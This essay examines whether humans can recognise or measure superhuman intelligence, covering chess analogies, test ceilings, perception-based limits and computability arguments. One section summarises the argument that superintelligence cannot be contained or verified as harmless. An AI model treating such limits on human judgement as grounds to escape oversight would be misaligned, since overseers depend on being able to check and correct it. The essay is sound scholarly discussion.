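# Can humans recognise and measure intelligence greater than their own?

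## What recognising or measuring a greater intelligence would involve

Whether people can recognise or measure intelligence greater than their own is an open question in the philosophy of mind and in research on artificial intelligence (AI). Mild versions of the problem are common. A patient choosing between two surgeons, for example, knows less about surgery than either of them. AI has made the question more pressing because some developers now aim to build systems that would outdo people at nearly everything, and people would have to judge whether a system more capable than themselves had reached that level. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations and examines what might come after it.

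In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, with "Mr. G", a grandmaster who has no prospect of the title. Yudkowsky's own chess is too weak for him to tell from their moves which of them is stronger. To predict either player's next move, he could only pick the best move he can find, so in the same position he would make the same guess for both. He still believes that Kasparov is better, and the belief is testable because Kasparov should win when the two play each other.

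### Four separate achievements

Discussions of superior minds often fail to distinguish between recognising, measuring, understanding and predicting them, and the beginner in this story can do some of these but not others. Recognising a superior mind means correctly judging that it is more capable than oneself, or than some other mind, without necessarily knowing by how much. Measuring it means placing it on a scale that orders minds and, ideally, gives the distance between them. Understanding it means knowing how it arrives at what it does. Predicting it means knowing beforehand what it will do.

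A beginner can recognise a greater intelligence if they can see its results. The lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* record that the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 at chess in 1997. Anyone could tell from the score who had won the match, without following the play.

A win alone does not show how much stronger the winner was. Yudkowsky describes the degree to which he thinks Kasparov is better as the probability he puts on "Kasparov wins" rather than on a draw or a win for Mr. G. A spectator who puts 60% on Kasparov and one who puts 95% on him both recognise him as the stronger player, but they disagree about the gap. Six games with a one-point margin settle very little of that disagreement, while a long record of games would settle most of it. The standard tool for this in chess is the Elo rating, which turns wins, draws and losses into a number for each player.

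Even a rating depends on strength being consistent from one opponent to the next. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) imagines a Deep Blue that defeats the world champion and then loses to an amateur, and asks whether it would count as good at chess. The question seldom comes up with human players, because someone who can beat a champion can nearly always beat a club player, but this need not be true of a machine.

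We can predict an outcome without understanding how it will be achieved. One reader, commenting under Yudkowsky's essay, points out that we know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, but his record is enough to forecast that he will. Understanding a mechanism fully also does not by itself let us predict its steps. The same reader notes that we know exactly how a room thermostat works, yet we cannot say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come into the room.

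Predicting a stronger player's moves is harder than predicting the outcome of the game. If the beginner could name each of Kasparov's moves in advance, he could play those moves himself and would no longer be a beginner. Almost by definition, a weaker player therefore cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves. Yudkowsky compares predicting the outcome to being a passenger in a strange city while a friend drives him to the airport. He cannot predict each turn, but he is confident about where the car will stop.

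The beginner can do this because he knows the goal. As Yudkowsky explains, he can foresee the end of the game because he knows what Kasparov is trying to bring about on the board. Chess also has rules that define winning, so the beginner can see for himself who won. If either were missing, he would find it much harder to judge. Someone watching two strangers play an unknown game for unknown stakes might see every move and still not learn who was better. Much of the disagreement about superior minds is about whether we would know their goals and be able to tell when they had achieved them, as we can with Kasparov.

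### Superintelligence and its three forms

A system that exceeds human performance across virtually all domains of interest is usually called a superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI) if it is artificial. Authors differ over which humans it must outperform. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared it with the best human brains, a definition that the AI Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* entry still quotes. Genewein and colleagues compare it with large, well-coordinated groups of experts.

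In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage of Bostrom's that Chen (2023) quotes in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

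A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform anything that exists now across many very general domains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* describes corporations as the closest thing today, although Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any current human group. A collective superintelligence does best on problems that its members can divide into parts, work on in parallel and check separately.

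The remaining form is quality superintelligence, a system at least as fast as a human mind and, in Bostrom's phrase, "vastly qualitatively smarter". In *Superintelligence 5*, her notes for a reading group on the book, Grace (2014) summarises it as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, whether or not the system is better or faster at what humans already do. Bostrom explains it by comparing humans with other animals. A dog that watches a whole game of chess will never learn the rules, and none of its own abilities would let it work out that one of the players was good at something.

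Quality is harder for a human to judge than speed or collective size because it is unclear how to quantify it. A clock can show that one mind finished in an hour what took another a year. The members of a collective can be counted, although their number is a poor guide to output. Grace suggests that one person thinking ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. She observes that it is not obvious what multiplying quality by a factor would mean, especially as a system can be better in different ways. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's book, makes the broader complaint that he never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify.

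A judge can also compensate for speed by waiting. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes growth in speed from growth in intelligence, and imagines outsiders recording an accelerating society of software minds and studying the recordings in slow motion. The method eventually fails because the lag keeps growing and the recording equipment cannot keep up. While it works, though, the outsiders are watching thoughts of a kind they could have had themselves. Slowing down a qualitatively better mind would not help them understand it, just as slowing down a game of chess would not help the dog.

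A system's hardware wouldn't necessarily reveal qualitative superintelligence either. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), which proposes limiting AI systems by restricting their memory and processing speed, concedes that a machine held to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so people judging a system that was at first only fast might later have the problem of judging quality as well.

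### How tests compare minds

Most attempts at measurement come down to some sort of test, and a few terms from testing recur throughout the dispute.

A norm-referenced test, such as an IQ test, scores each person against a population of test-takers. Psychologists usually set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. If scores follow a bell curve exactly, about one person in 740 scores above 145, and about one of the roughly eight billion people now alive would score above 195. Beyond that point there are no people to compare against, so if a machine outscored everyone, the test could rank it first but could not measure how far ahead it was.

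A criterion-referenced test uses a fixed standard instead. A learner driver has to park between the lines, however well the other candidates park. In Burden's running example, a maze solver, the percentage of mazes solved has little value unless the evaluator knows how hard they were, since all of them might have been trivial. Burden prefers to report a property of the system, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve. This measure doesn't refer to human performance, and there is no obvious limit to how large a maze can be. But someone still has to decide that mazes are worth testing, and the equivalent choice for intelligence in general is much more open to dispute.

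Many AI tests mix the two approaches. They set fixed problems and compare a machine's score with a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same test. The group needs stating because ten passers-by with five minutes each will produce a very different baseline from ten professors with a week. Genewein and colleagues also call the human threshold a moving target, because people with better technology and education can do more than their predecessors could.

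A test reaches its ceiling, which researchers also call saturation, when the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Burden notes that two systems scoring 99% may differ in ability if the test distinguishes poorly between high performers.

The chess beginner can hit a ceiling when he tests the two grandmasters only by playing them himself. If he plays twenty games against each and loses all forty, both have perfect scores and he can't tell which is stronger. The results establish only a capability floor, which is the least ability that a result proves. Each grandmaster plays at least well enough to beat him every time, but the results don't show how much better than that he is. To find out which is stronger, the beginner needs a harder test, such as a match between them.

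Failing an intelligence test is weaker evidence of low intelligence than it looks. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written test, at least partly because it cannot read. The score puts no upper limit on the dog's intelligence. A machine that fails a test designed for people may have failed for a similarly irrelevant reason.

### Where the positions part

Five positions recur in the literature. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, holds that human abilities are only a subset of what a fully general system could do, and that people look for intelligence only in the domains they can easily comprehend. Hutter goes further, suggesting that a society of increasing intelligence may become indistinguishable from noise to outside observers. Yudkowsky's chess example illustrates the opposite view, that superiority shows in results a weaker mind can check. Genewein and colleagues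 base their account on the Legg–Hutter score, which makes no reference to humans. It averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Yampolskiy quotes, denies that general intelligence exists, which leaves it unclear what a single scale of it would measure.

Some of these positions are compatible. Hutter helped to devise the Legg–Hutter score and co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, and he can consistently hold both of his views. A formula may put minds in a definite order even if no human could work out that order by watching them. Whether intelligence can be measured is therefore a separate question from whether humans can measure it.

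Yampolskiy and those who trust results disagree about whether the tasks people can check are a fair guide to the rest of what a superior mind can do. A related dispute is whether checking work takes much less skill than producing it. In chess, recognising checkmate is far easier than forcing it, and judging a mind by its results depends on something similar being true of scientific theories, military plans and other work without set rules for success. The Legg–Hutter score is hard to apply because nobody can run an agent through every computable task, and Genewein and colleagues use it as a guide to thinking without calculating it. LeCun's objection applies to all of these views, because a mind could be far above us in some respects and below us in others, with no fact about which is more intelligent overall. People also disagree about how much this would matter in practice. Yampolskiy thinks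 that an AI need only surpass people in a few strategic domains to be dangerous.

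## The argument that human abilities would be only a part of a superior system's

Yampolskiy's view that human abilities are a subset of what a fully general system could do casts doubt on testing. If a system could do everything people can do and a great deal more, an examination made up of things people can do would be too easy for it, and its marks would tell the examiners very little. The subset argument can be set out in steps:

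1. A sufficiently advanced system could do every task that people can do, and others that no person can do.
2. The tests that people write contain only tasks that people can do.
3. Such a system would therefore get full marks on any test that people write.
4. Two such systems could differ enormously in what else they can do, and both would still get full marks.
5. Tests that people write therefore cannot show how far such a system exceeds people, or which of two such systems is more capable.

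No single author seems to have put the argument in this form, so this section reconstructs it from several. The closest version is in Yampolskiy's *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), which defines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an agent that can learn anything another agent can learn, and concludes that humans have only some of the capabilities it would have. The claim about tests comes from a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. The remaining steps apply the familiar problem of a test ceiling. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) uses a formal argument to reach a similar conclusion, that even exhaustive testing gives only a lower bound on a system's ability.

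The claim that some tasks are beyond every person has good support. LeCun's example is the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain along about a million fibres. If a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order, all the information would still arrive, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The visual part of the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the image. A learning program that didn't assume which inputs were neighbours would be unaffected by the scrambling.

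Chollet's examples are closer to ordinary puzzles. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. People also can't handle spaces of four or more dimensions effectively. These problems are harder for people just because they are far from what human brains evolved to do, and nothing in how the problems are stated marks them as harder.

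### Two unequal systems with the same score

Suppose people can do exactly 100 kinds of task, and a test has one question on each. System A can do all 100 and a thousand other kinds of task. System B can do all 100 and a million others. Both score 100, although B can do about 909 times as many kinds of task as A.

If T is the set of tasks on the test and S is the set of tasks a system can do, the score out of 100 is

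score = 100 × |T ∩ S| / |T|,

where the bars mean "the number of tasks in" and T ∩ S is the set of tasks that belong to both. Once S contains the whole of T, the fraction equals 1 and the score stays at 100 whatever else S contains. A longer test would not help if its extra questions came from the same 100 kinds.

The difficulty is where the questions come from. If an examiner had a complete list of two million kinds of task, including everything either system can do, and drew twenty questions from it at random, they could expect B to answer about ten and A almost certainly none. Those twenty questions would distinguish the two systems, which no number of human questions could do, but nobody has such a list.

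The example also depends on tasks being countable. Multiplying ten-digit numbers and multiplying eleven-digit numbers could be two kinds of task or one. If B's extra million tasks were all multiplications of different lengths, and A's extra thousand included new branches of science, most people would call A the more capable system. The subset argument shows that the test score leaves out the difference between A and B, but it provides no way to measure the size of that difference.

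### Speed, efficiency and sustainability

If two systems both earned perfect scores, an examiner could still compare how fast they worked, what resources they used, and whether they could keep working. No author appears to have extended the subset argument to these measures, but it extends to them naturally, because each is usually interpreted by comparison with people.

Timed tests work on people because human brains run at broadly similar speeds, so finishing early suggests someone has understood the problem well. A computer may finish early only because its hardware is fast. Legg and Hutter (2006) point out in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that are trivial for a machine and so cannot be used to judge its intelligence.

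We can still calculate a ratio of speeds when people can finish the task. If an expert needs ten hours and a system needs six minutes, the system is 100 times faster. But some tasks have no human time to divide by. Yampolskiy suggests identifying them by estimating how fast an average person learns and showing that 120 years, a very optimistic lifespan, would not be enough. At 250 words a minute, without sleep, a person would read about 16 billion words in 120 years. Some text collections used to train AI models contain three trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take well over a hundred such lives to read. We could estimate the human time at many thousands of years, but no one could live long enough to confirm it.

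The limit also applies only to individuals. A research field whose members hand on their work may be able to complete a task that takes longer than a lifetime, and Yampolskiy himself accepts that an AI that outperformed every individual might not outperform humanity as a whole. When even a comparison with humanity as a whole fails, examiners can still compare how long different systems take, or check whether a system meets a deadline. A forecast of tomorrow's weather, for example, is useless if it takes two days to compute.

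Efficiency is output per unit of some resource, such as money, energy, training examples or human effort. An employer choosing between a person and a machine has good reason to compare their efficiency, but the comparison is less useful for measuring intelligence because machine costs change so quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. If a person does a job for $50 and a system needs $5,000 of computing, the hundredfold gap would close at that rate in under three and a half years, even if the system learned nothing new. As with speed, the comparison can't be made for a job that no human can do, because there is no human efficiency to measure.

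The remaining comparison is with the fewest resources any system could use. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, and the same limit applies to a 20-watt computer. For learning from data, Genewein and colleagues take the limit from AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that no computer can run. They also note that analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital, so a digital system that outdid people at every task might still be less energy-efficient than a brain.

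Sustainability is whether an activity can be kept up on the resources available. In people it depends on stamina, health and lifespan, which are poor guides to a machine. An AI system can be paused, copied with its memories intact and moved to a new computer when the old one wears out, but it still needs electricity, chips, cooling and someone to pay for them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Another ten years at that rate would multiply annual spending by about 9,500, and it is hard to imagine any economy supporting that. A machine's sustainability is therefore better judged by comparing the resources it consumes with the supply.

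### Physical and logical limits

A superintelligence would face other limits too. No signal travels faster than light, so a system with parts on opposite sides of the Earth would need at least a fifteenth of a second to send a message between them along the surface. Genewein and colleagues also list Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation and the Bekenstein bound on how much information a finite region with finite energy can hold. Some limits are logical, such as the impossibility of a program that can always determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Others come from ignorance, because measurements have finite precision and no observer has a complete record of the world.

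The need to wait for the physical world may matter sooner than any of these. Suppose that a research project takes people ten months, eight of them spent thinking and two waiting for cells to grow. A system that thought a million times faster would finish in just over two months, which makes it only about five times faster overall. In general, if a fraction w of the work is unavoidable waiting and a system does the rest k times faster, the overall gain is

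1 / (w + (1 − w)/k),

which can never exceed 1/w. Simulation can shorten the waiting, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that it will be precise enough for complex systems such as organisms, economies or the weather.

These limits are the same for every mind, so in principle they could replace human performance as a reference, but they give little guidance about particular abilities. Perfect chess would require a search too large for any foreseeable computer, yet chess programs beat every human player without it. To show that some achievement was out of reach, a theorist would have to prove that even good approximate solutions would take too much computation, and according to Genewein and colleagues there are few such results. A superintelligence could not do everything, but for most of the things people hope or fear it might do, such as curing ageing, we don't know whether they are possible.

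### Why human tests contain human tasks

Part of Chollet's charge against intelligence tests is that they contain only tasks people can perform and immediately recognise, because there would be no point in including anything else. Test designers have a sound statistical reason for this. If a fraction p of test-takers answer a question correctly, the variance of the results on that question is p(1 − p), which is greatest when half of them succeed and zero when everyone fails. A question that nobody can answer can't separate one person from another, so a competent designer removes it. This is the right procedure for comparing people, but it removes the questions that might separate two superhuman systems.

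The other part of the charge is about validation, which means checking that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists do this partly by showing that scores predict other outcomes, such as success at school, and Chollet observes that they choose outcomes people value. If no human institution rewarded an ability, there would be no record of such outcomes to check a test against.

Yampolskiy compares the result to a drunkard who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), an interview about a test he helped design, the computer scientist Hector Zenil similarly complains that most AI tests, even those for language models, are based on what one would expect from an intelligent human. Hernandez-Orallo connects the problem to safety in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* (2017). He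 doubts that discussion of superintelligence's dangers can get far without an effective way to measure intelligence, including kinds we don't yet know.

Legg and Hutter argue that writing a separate test for each kind of mind, as psychologists do for children and adults, fails when the minds differ profoundly in their senses, speed and surroundings, because the results would not be on a common scale.

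Even on human tasks, a test that is valid for people may measure something else in a machine. Burden's main example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common item in IQ tests. The test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of symbols with one missing and picks the symbol that completes the pattern. In people, success correlates with fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Computer models have outscored most people on these puzzles since the 1990s. But researchers first translated the puzzles into a convenient form and encoded many of the relevant features by hand, so the researchers supplied much of the intelligence behind those scores.

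Burden argues that the link between the grid puzzles and fluid intelligence probably depends on test-takers having similar brains and a shared evolutionary history. The abilities people use to solve the puzzles also help them with many other new problems, but a program could solve every puzzle and be unable to do anything else. He compares this to an animal experiment that tested whether newly hatched chicks understand that a hidden object still exists. The experiment relied on the chicks becoming attached to a plastic cylinder and following it. An AI system forms no such attachment, so the same procedure couldn't test whether it understands this.

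This weakens the subset argument's comparison of the two perfect scorers, which relies on a score of 100 proving that a system has at least the abilities of a person with the same score. If Burden is right, the score proves only that the system can answer questions of those kinds, and the system may lack other abilities that the person has.

### Objections to the premises

The premise that people's tests contain only tasks people can do is too strong, and Yampolskiy's own examples count against it. He lists things that AI systems could do by 2021 and people could not, such as extracting passwords from the sound of typing and predicting from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. Researchers could test these abilities because they had another way to get the answers, such as asking patients whether they smoke.

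A defender can weaken the premise to say that people's tests contain only tasks that people can think of and mark. The argument is still valid, but it no longer covers everything beyond human ability, only tasks that nobody would think to set or whose answers nobody can check. How many such tasks there are depends on how much of a superior system's work weaker minds can check.

Current systems lack some human skills, so they do not fit the premise that a superior system would have them all. Genewein and colleagues describe them as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, with clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. While such gaps last, questions that people find easy can still separate one system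 from another, but the gaps on any given test may close quickly. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports rapid gains even on mathematics problems that take experts hours or days.

One reply is that the argument concerns future systems. Yampolskiy defines AGI so that it includes every narrower AI, which makes the premise true by definition but doesn't show that anyone will build such a system. He also infers from definitions that AGI would already be superintelligence and that the rise to superintelligence would be abrupt, but how quickly real machines improve is an empirical question.

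A better reply is that the argument holds even if the premise is only partly true. Suppose system A lacks three of the 100 human skills but can do a thousand other things, while system B lacks eight but can do a million other things. They no longer tie, but the test now ranks A first, with 97 to B's 92. Gaps in human skills make the ranking less trustworthy, because the test deducts a point for each missing human skill but doesn't measure any other abilities.

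### The abstraction barrier

A more fundamental objection is that there may be less beyond human ability than the subset argument supposes. One version, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, is the hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on the products of human thought may be confined to human concepts. Genewein's co-author Alexander Lerchner bases it on the claim that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because doing so requires an agent with experience to connect symbols to the physical world.

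Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models did not have to discover these concepts, because people had already written them down. On this view, today's models may be making rapid progress on tests by mastering what people already understand, and their superhuman performance may be due entirely to speed and memory.

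If the hypothesis is correct, the extra abilities of a system trained in this way would be less alien than the subset argument suggests. The system might do things that no person could finish in a lifetime, but each step would use ideas that people already have. Human examiners would be limited more by time than by understanding. A recent case seems to fit this description. Nautilus reports that an amateur researcher gave ChatGPT a 60-year-old problem, Erdős Problem #1196, that ChatGPT supplied the main breakthrough, and that leading mathematicians then verified the result. People had posed the problem and could follow the solution, although they had not found it themselves in decades of trying.

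The thought experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Nobody has run it, and it compares a model that can only read with a civilisation that spent centuries building instruments and making observations. A brilliant person who spent a lifetime in a seventeenth-century library would probably not have arrived at general relativity either. The imagined result might therefore reflect the need for experiments more than the limits of AI. Yampolskiy's retina example also counts against the thought experiment, since it involved finding a pattern in images that people had not noticed, although "smoker" is itself a human category.

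Genewein and colleagues offer two replies of their own. Large groups of AI systems might together far exceed human ability even if each member stayed near human level. New training methods might also let systems form concepts directly from sensor data and by acting in the world, which would remove the barrier. Such a system would have to test its ideas against physical reality, however, so the speed of experiments could limit its progress. People might find a new concept hard to grasp, but some of the evidence for it would come from experiments they could watch and repeat.

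## Formal arguments that a weaker judge cannot certify a stronger mind

The subset argument concerns what a test contains. Three formal arguments concern the judge, who marks the test or watches the system at work, and they would still apply if the test contained the right questions. The first starts from the limits of a judge's perception, the second from a theorem about computer programs, and the third from the difficulty of predicting a stronger player's moves. Certifying something means establishing it beyond doubt, which is more demanding than recognising it, so a judge can have very good evidence for a claim that nobody could certify.

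### A judge can certify only the differences it perceives

*What Lies Beyond Perception*, a preprint by Ahmed Mahran, starts from the idea that a judge cannot reward a difference it does not perceive. Mahran describes any agent, human or machine, by which inputs it can tell apart. Two inputs s and t belong to the same class if the agent cannot tell them apart, that is, if P(s) = P(t), where P(s) is what the agent perceives when it receives s. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. Mahran assumes that an input affects an agent's reply only through what the agent perceives, so the agent must give the same reply to any two inputs in one class.

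Suppose the inputs are eight tones, very close in pitch and numbered 1 to 8 from lowest to highest. A judge plays one of them, and the examinee has to play back a tone that sounds the same to the judge. Mahran calls this the echo test. The judge can't tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, 5 from 6, or 7 from 8, so he sorts the eight tones into four classes. There are three examinees. Ada hears eight different tones, Ben hears the same four classes as the judge, and Cleo hears only two classes, low (1 to 4) and high (5 to 8).

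Ada can play back exactly what she heard, so she can score eight out of eight. Ben can tell which of the judge's classes a tone belongs to, and the judge accepts either tone in that class, so he can also score eight. Cleo has to give the same reply to every low tone. If she plays tone 1, the judge accepts it for tones 1 and 2 and rejects it for 3 and 4. Whatever she plays, she can pass for only two low tones and two high ones, so her best possible score is four.

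Guessing would not help Cleo for long. If she varies her replies at random, her chance of passing on both tone 1 and tone 3 is at most one in four. If the judge plays both tones five times, her chance of passing all ten trials is at most 4⁻⁵, or about one in a thousand.

The judge has learned that Ada and Ben hear at least as finely as he does, but not whether either hears more finely. He could not find out by asking different questions, because he can grade a test only if the acceptable answers are the same for any two tones that sound alike to him. Ada and Ben can both pass every such test, since each can work out what the judge would have heard and answer accordingly. Mahran proves that no test the judge can grade reveals more about which tones an examinee can tell apart than the echo test does.

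A failure is harder to interpret than a pass. Suppose a fourth examinee, Dev, confuses tones 4 and 5 but hears every other difference. The judge hears 4 and 5 as different, so Dev must fail on one of them. Dev can therefore score at most seven, although he hears seven different tones, while Ben can score eight and hears only four. Mahran expects most pairs of differently built agents to be related in this way, with each drawing some distinctions that the other misses. In such cases the echo test ranks examinees by how well they reproduce the judge's own distinctions, so it may rank an examinee who hears more differences below one who hears fewer.

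### What the perception argument leaves open

Mahran's theory is about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A doctor who can't distinguish two rashes that need different treatments will treat at least one of them wrongly. But a tape recorder could pass the echo test perfectly without understanding music, and in Mahran's terms it would be as sharp as Ada. A pass therefore establishes a minimum for what an examinee can discriminate, and an examinee far above that minimum might still be bad at every task anyone cares about.

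The judge can also raise his own limit. With an electronic tuner he could separate all eight tones, and Ben would then fail. Adding a second judge might work just as well. Suppose tones 2 and 3 sound alike to her, as do 4 and 5, and 6 and 7, while 1 and 8 each sound distinct. She hears five classes and the first judge hears four, but every pair of tones sounds different to at least one of them, so together they separate all eight. Ten judges with the same hearing as the first would still separate only four classes. On Mahran's account, a panel's limit depends on how much its members' perception varies.

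The best reply to the argument is that judges can confirm a difference they cannot perceive if they have a record of it. Suppose a judge hears no difference between tones 1 and 2. An assistant tosses a coin to choose one, plays it and writes down its number, and Ada then says which one it was. If her answers match the assistant's list twenty times out of twenty, the judge should believe that she hears a difference, because guessing would produce that result only about once in a million attempts. In Mahran's terms, the list is an extra instrument that separates the tones. Researchers used the same kind of record when they predicted from retinal photographs whether patients smoked, and checked the predictions by asking the patients. This method doesn't work for distinctions that nobody can record.

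Two of the theory's idealisations also matter in practice. First, Mahran treats a pair of inputs as either separate or identical to an agent, but real perception is graded. A listener who barely hears the difference between two tones might correctly call tone 2 the higher one in 55% of trials. Over a thousand trials, he would be right about 550 times, a score that a guesser would reach less than once in a thousand attempts. Mahran leaves open whether his results extend to graded perception. Second, the judge has to try every input to guarantee the floor. This is easy with eight tones but impossible with all the prompts that someone could type into a language model, so real tests are weaker than the theory suggests.

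### No algorithm can decide the question for every program

The next argument comes from computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and cannot work out. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) mainly argues that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. It adds, in a single paragraph, that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the article in 2021, and a Max Planck Society press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, repeated the claim about recognition.

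Both claims rest on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run for ever. The checker's prediction about this program would be wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

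Alfonseca and colleagues show that no infallible test for harm can exist. They take any program T and input I, and add an instruction that harms people only after T finishes. The combined program does harm if and only if T halts on I, so an infallible test for harm would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

The argument about superintelligence uses Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The proof follows the same pattern. Let S be a superintelligent program, assuming one is possible. Let W be a program that runs program T on input I, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like S. W is superintelligent if T stops, but never answers any question if T runs forever. An infallible test for superintelligence, applied to W, would therefore show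 whether T stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program and input.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, extends this approach to other traits, such as being moral, but rejects the conclusion about intelligence. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on a program's answers. It does not cover having exactly twelve internal states, which anyone can check by counting them. Fox conjectures that intelligence also depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year over every reply, he suggests, people would have thought it less intelligent, and a superintelligence must by definition beat people even at very fast chess. Every program has slower versions that give identical answers, so Rice's theorem does not apply to a property that depends on speed. In the proof above, T might stop only after a billion years, and W would be useless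 until then, although it would eventually answer as S does. Fox concludes that it remains open whether an algorithm could decide if an arbitrary machine is superintelligent.

Adding a speed requirement may not make superintelligence decidable, however. Suppose that W runs T for only as many steps as there are characters in the question. W then answers as S would if T is still running, and prints nonsense if T has stopped. If T never stops, W is always as good as S and only slightly slower. If T does stop, W prints nonsense for every question above a certain length. Telling these cases apart would again solve the halting problem, so superintelligence remains undecidable as long as a slight slowdown doesn't disqualify a program and the definition demands good answers to questions of any length.

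A definition could instead set a maximum length for questions, a time limit for answers and a fixed way of marking them. Whether a mind meets the definition would then be decidable in principle, because a tester could try every question. There are about 10³⁰¹ different questions of 1,000 bits, roughly 125 characters of text, so no tester could do this in practice. The obstacle for any real test is therefore the number of possible questions, not the halting problem.

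### Why a theorem about all programs says little about one machine

The undecidability argument does not depend on the judge being weaker than the mind it judges. Fox argues that no physical machine, however intelligent, can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. If he is right, neither a person nor a superintelligence can solve the halting problem. The subject does not have to be a superior mind either. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it adds two numbers correctly, yet people have good grounds for trusting their calculators.

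The theorem rules out only a single method that gives the right verdict on every program. As Fox points out, it does not follow that any particular program is beyond judgement. The busy beaver, an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues, shows the difference. It is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, out of all programs of a very simple type with a given number of internal states. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a busy beaver. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the record for a five-state program was 4,098 symbols, written in 47,176,870 steps. Researchers believed that about 40 other five-state programs would run for ever but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases and confirmed the record.

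Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. Engineers can prove that some restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, behave as intended. But they argue that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics and poverty. They also concede that people use smartphones every day without proof that the devices are safe, but doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, answers that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety.

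The same answer applies to recognition. A judge assessing one machine needs evidence about that machine, such as a record of what it has done, and the theorem doesn't rule out collecting it. Engineers also design their machines instead of receiving arbitrary ones, which should make the machines easier to assess. Fox thinks this advantage is shrinking, because even the builders of today's most advanced systems understand little of how those systems work.

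### No one can predict every move of a stronger player

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, but never did. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong named after him, explains the reasoning using Deep Blue as an example.

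Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play chess equally well by making those moves. Yampolskiy (2019) generalises this argument and presents it as a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans.

The argument works only if the weaker player can make his predictions in time to use them. Deep Blue's programmers had its code, so in principle they could have worked out its moves by hand. But the machine examined up to about 200 million positions a second, and someone checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce a single second of its search. The weaker player must also be able to carry out the actions he predicts. This is easy in chess, but a spectator who knew exactly where a surgeon would cut still could not operate. The argument also fails in very simple games such as noughts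 and crosses, where people already know the best play. And it rules out predicting all of a stronger player's moves, but even a beginner can often predict some, such as the recapture of a piece.

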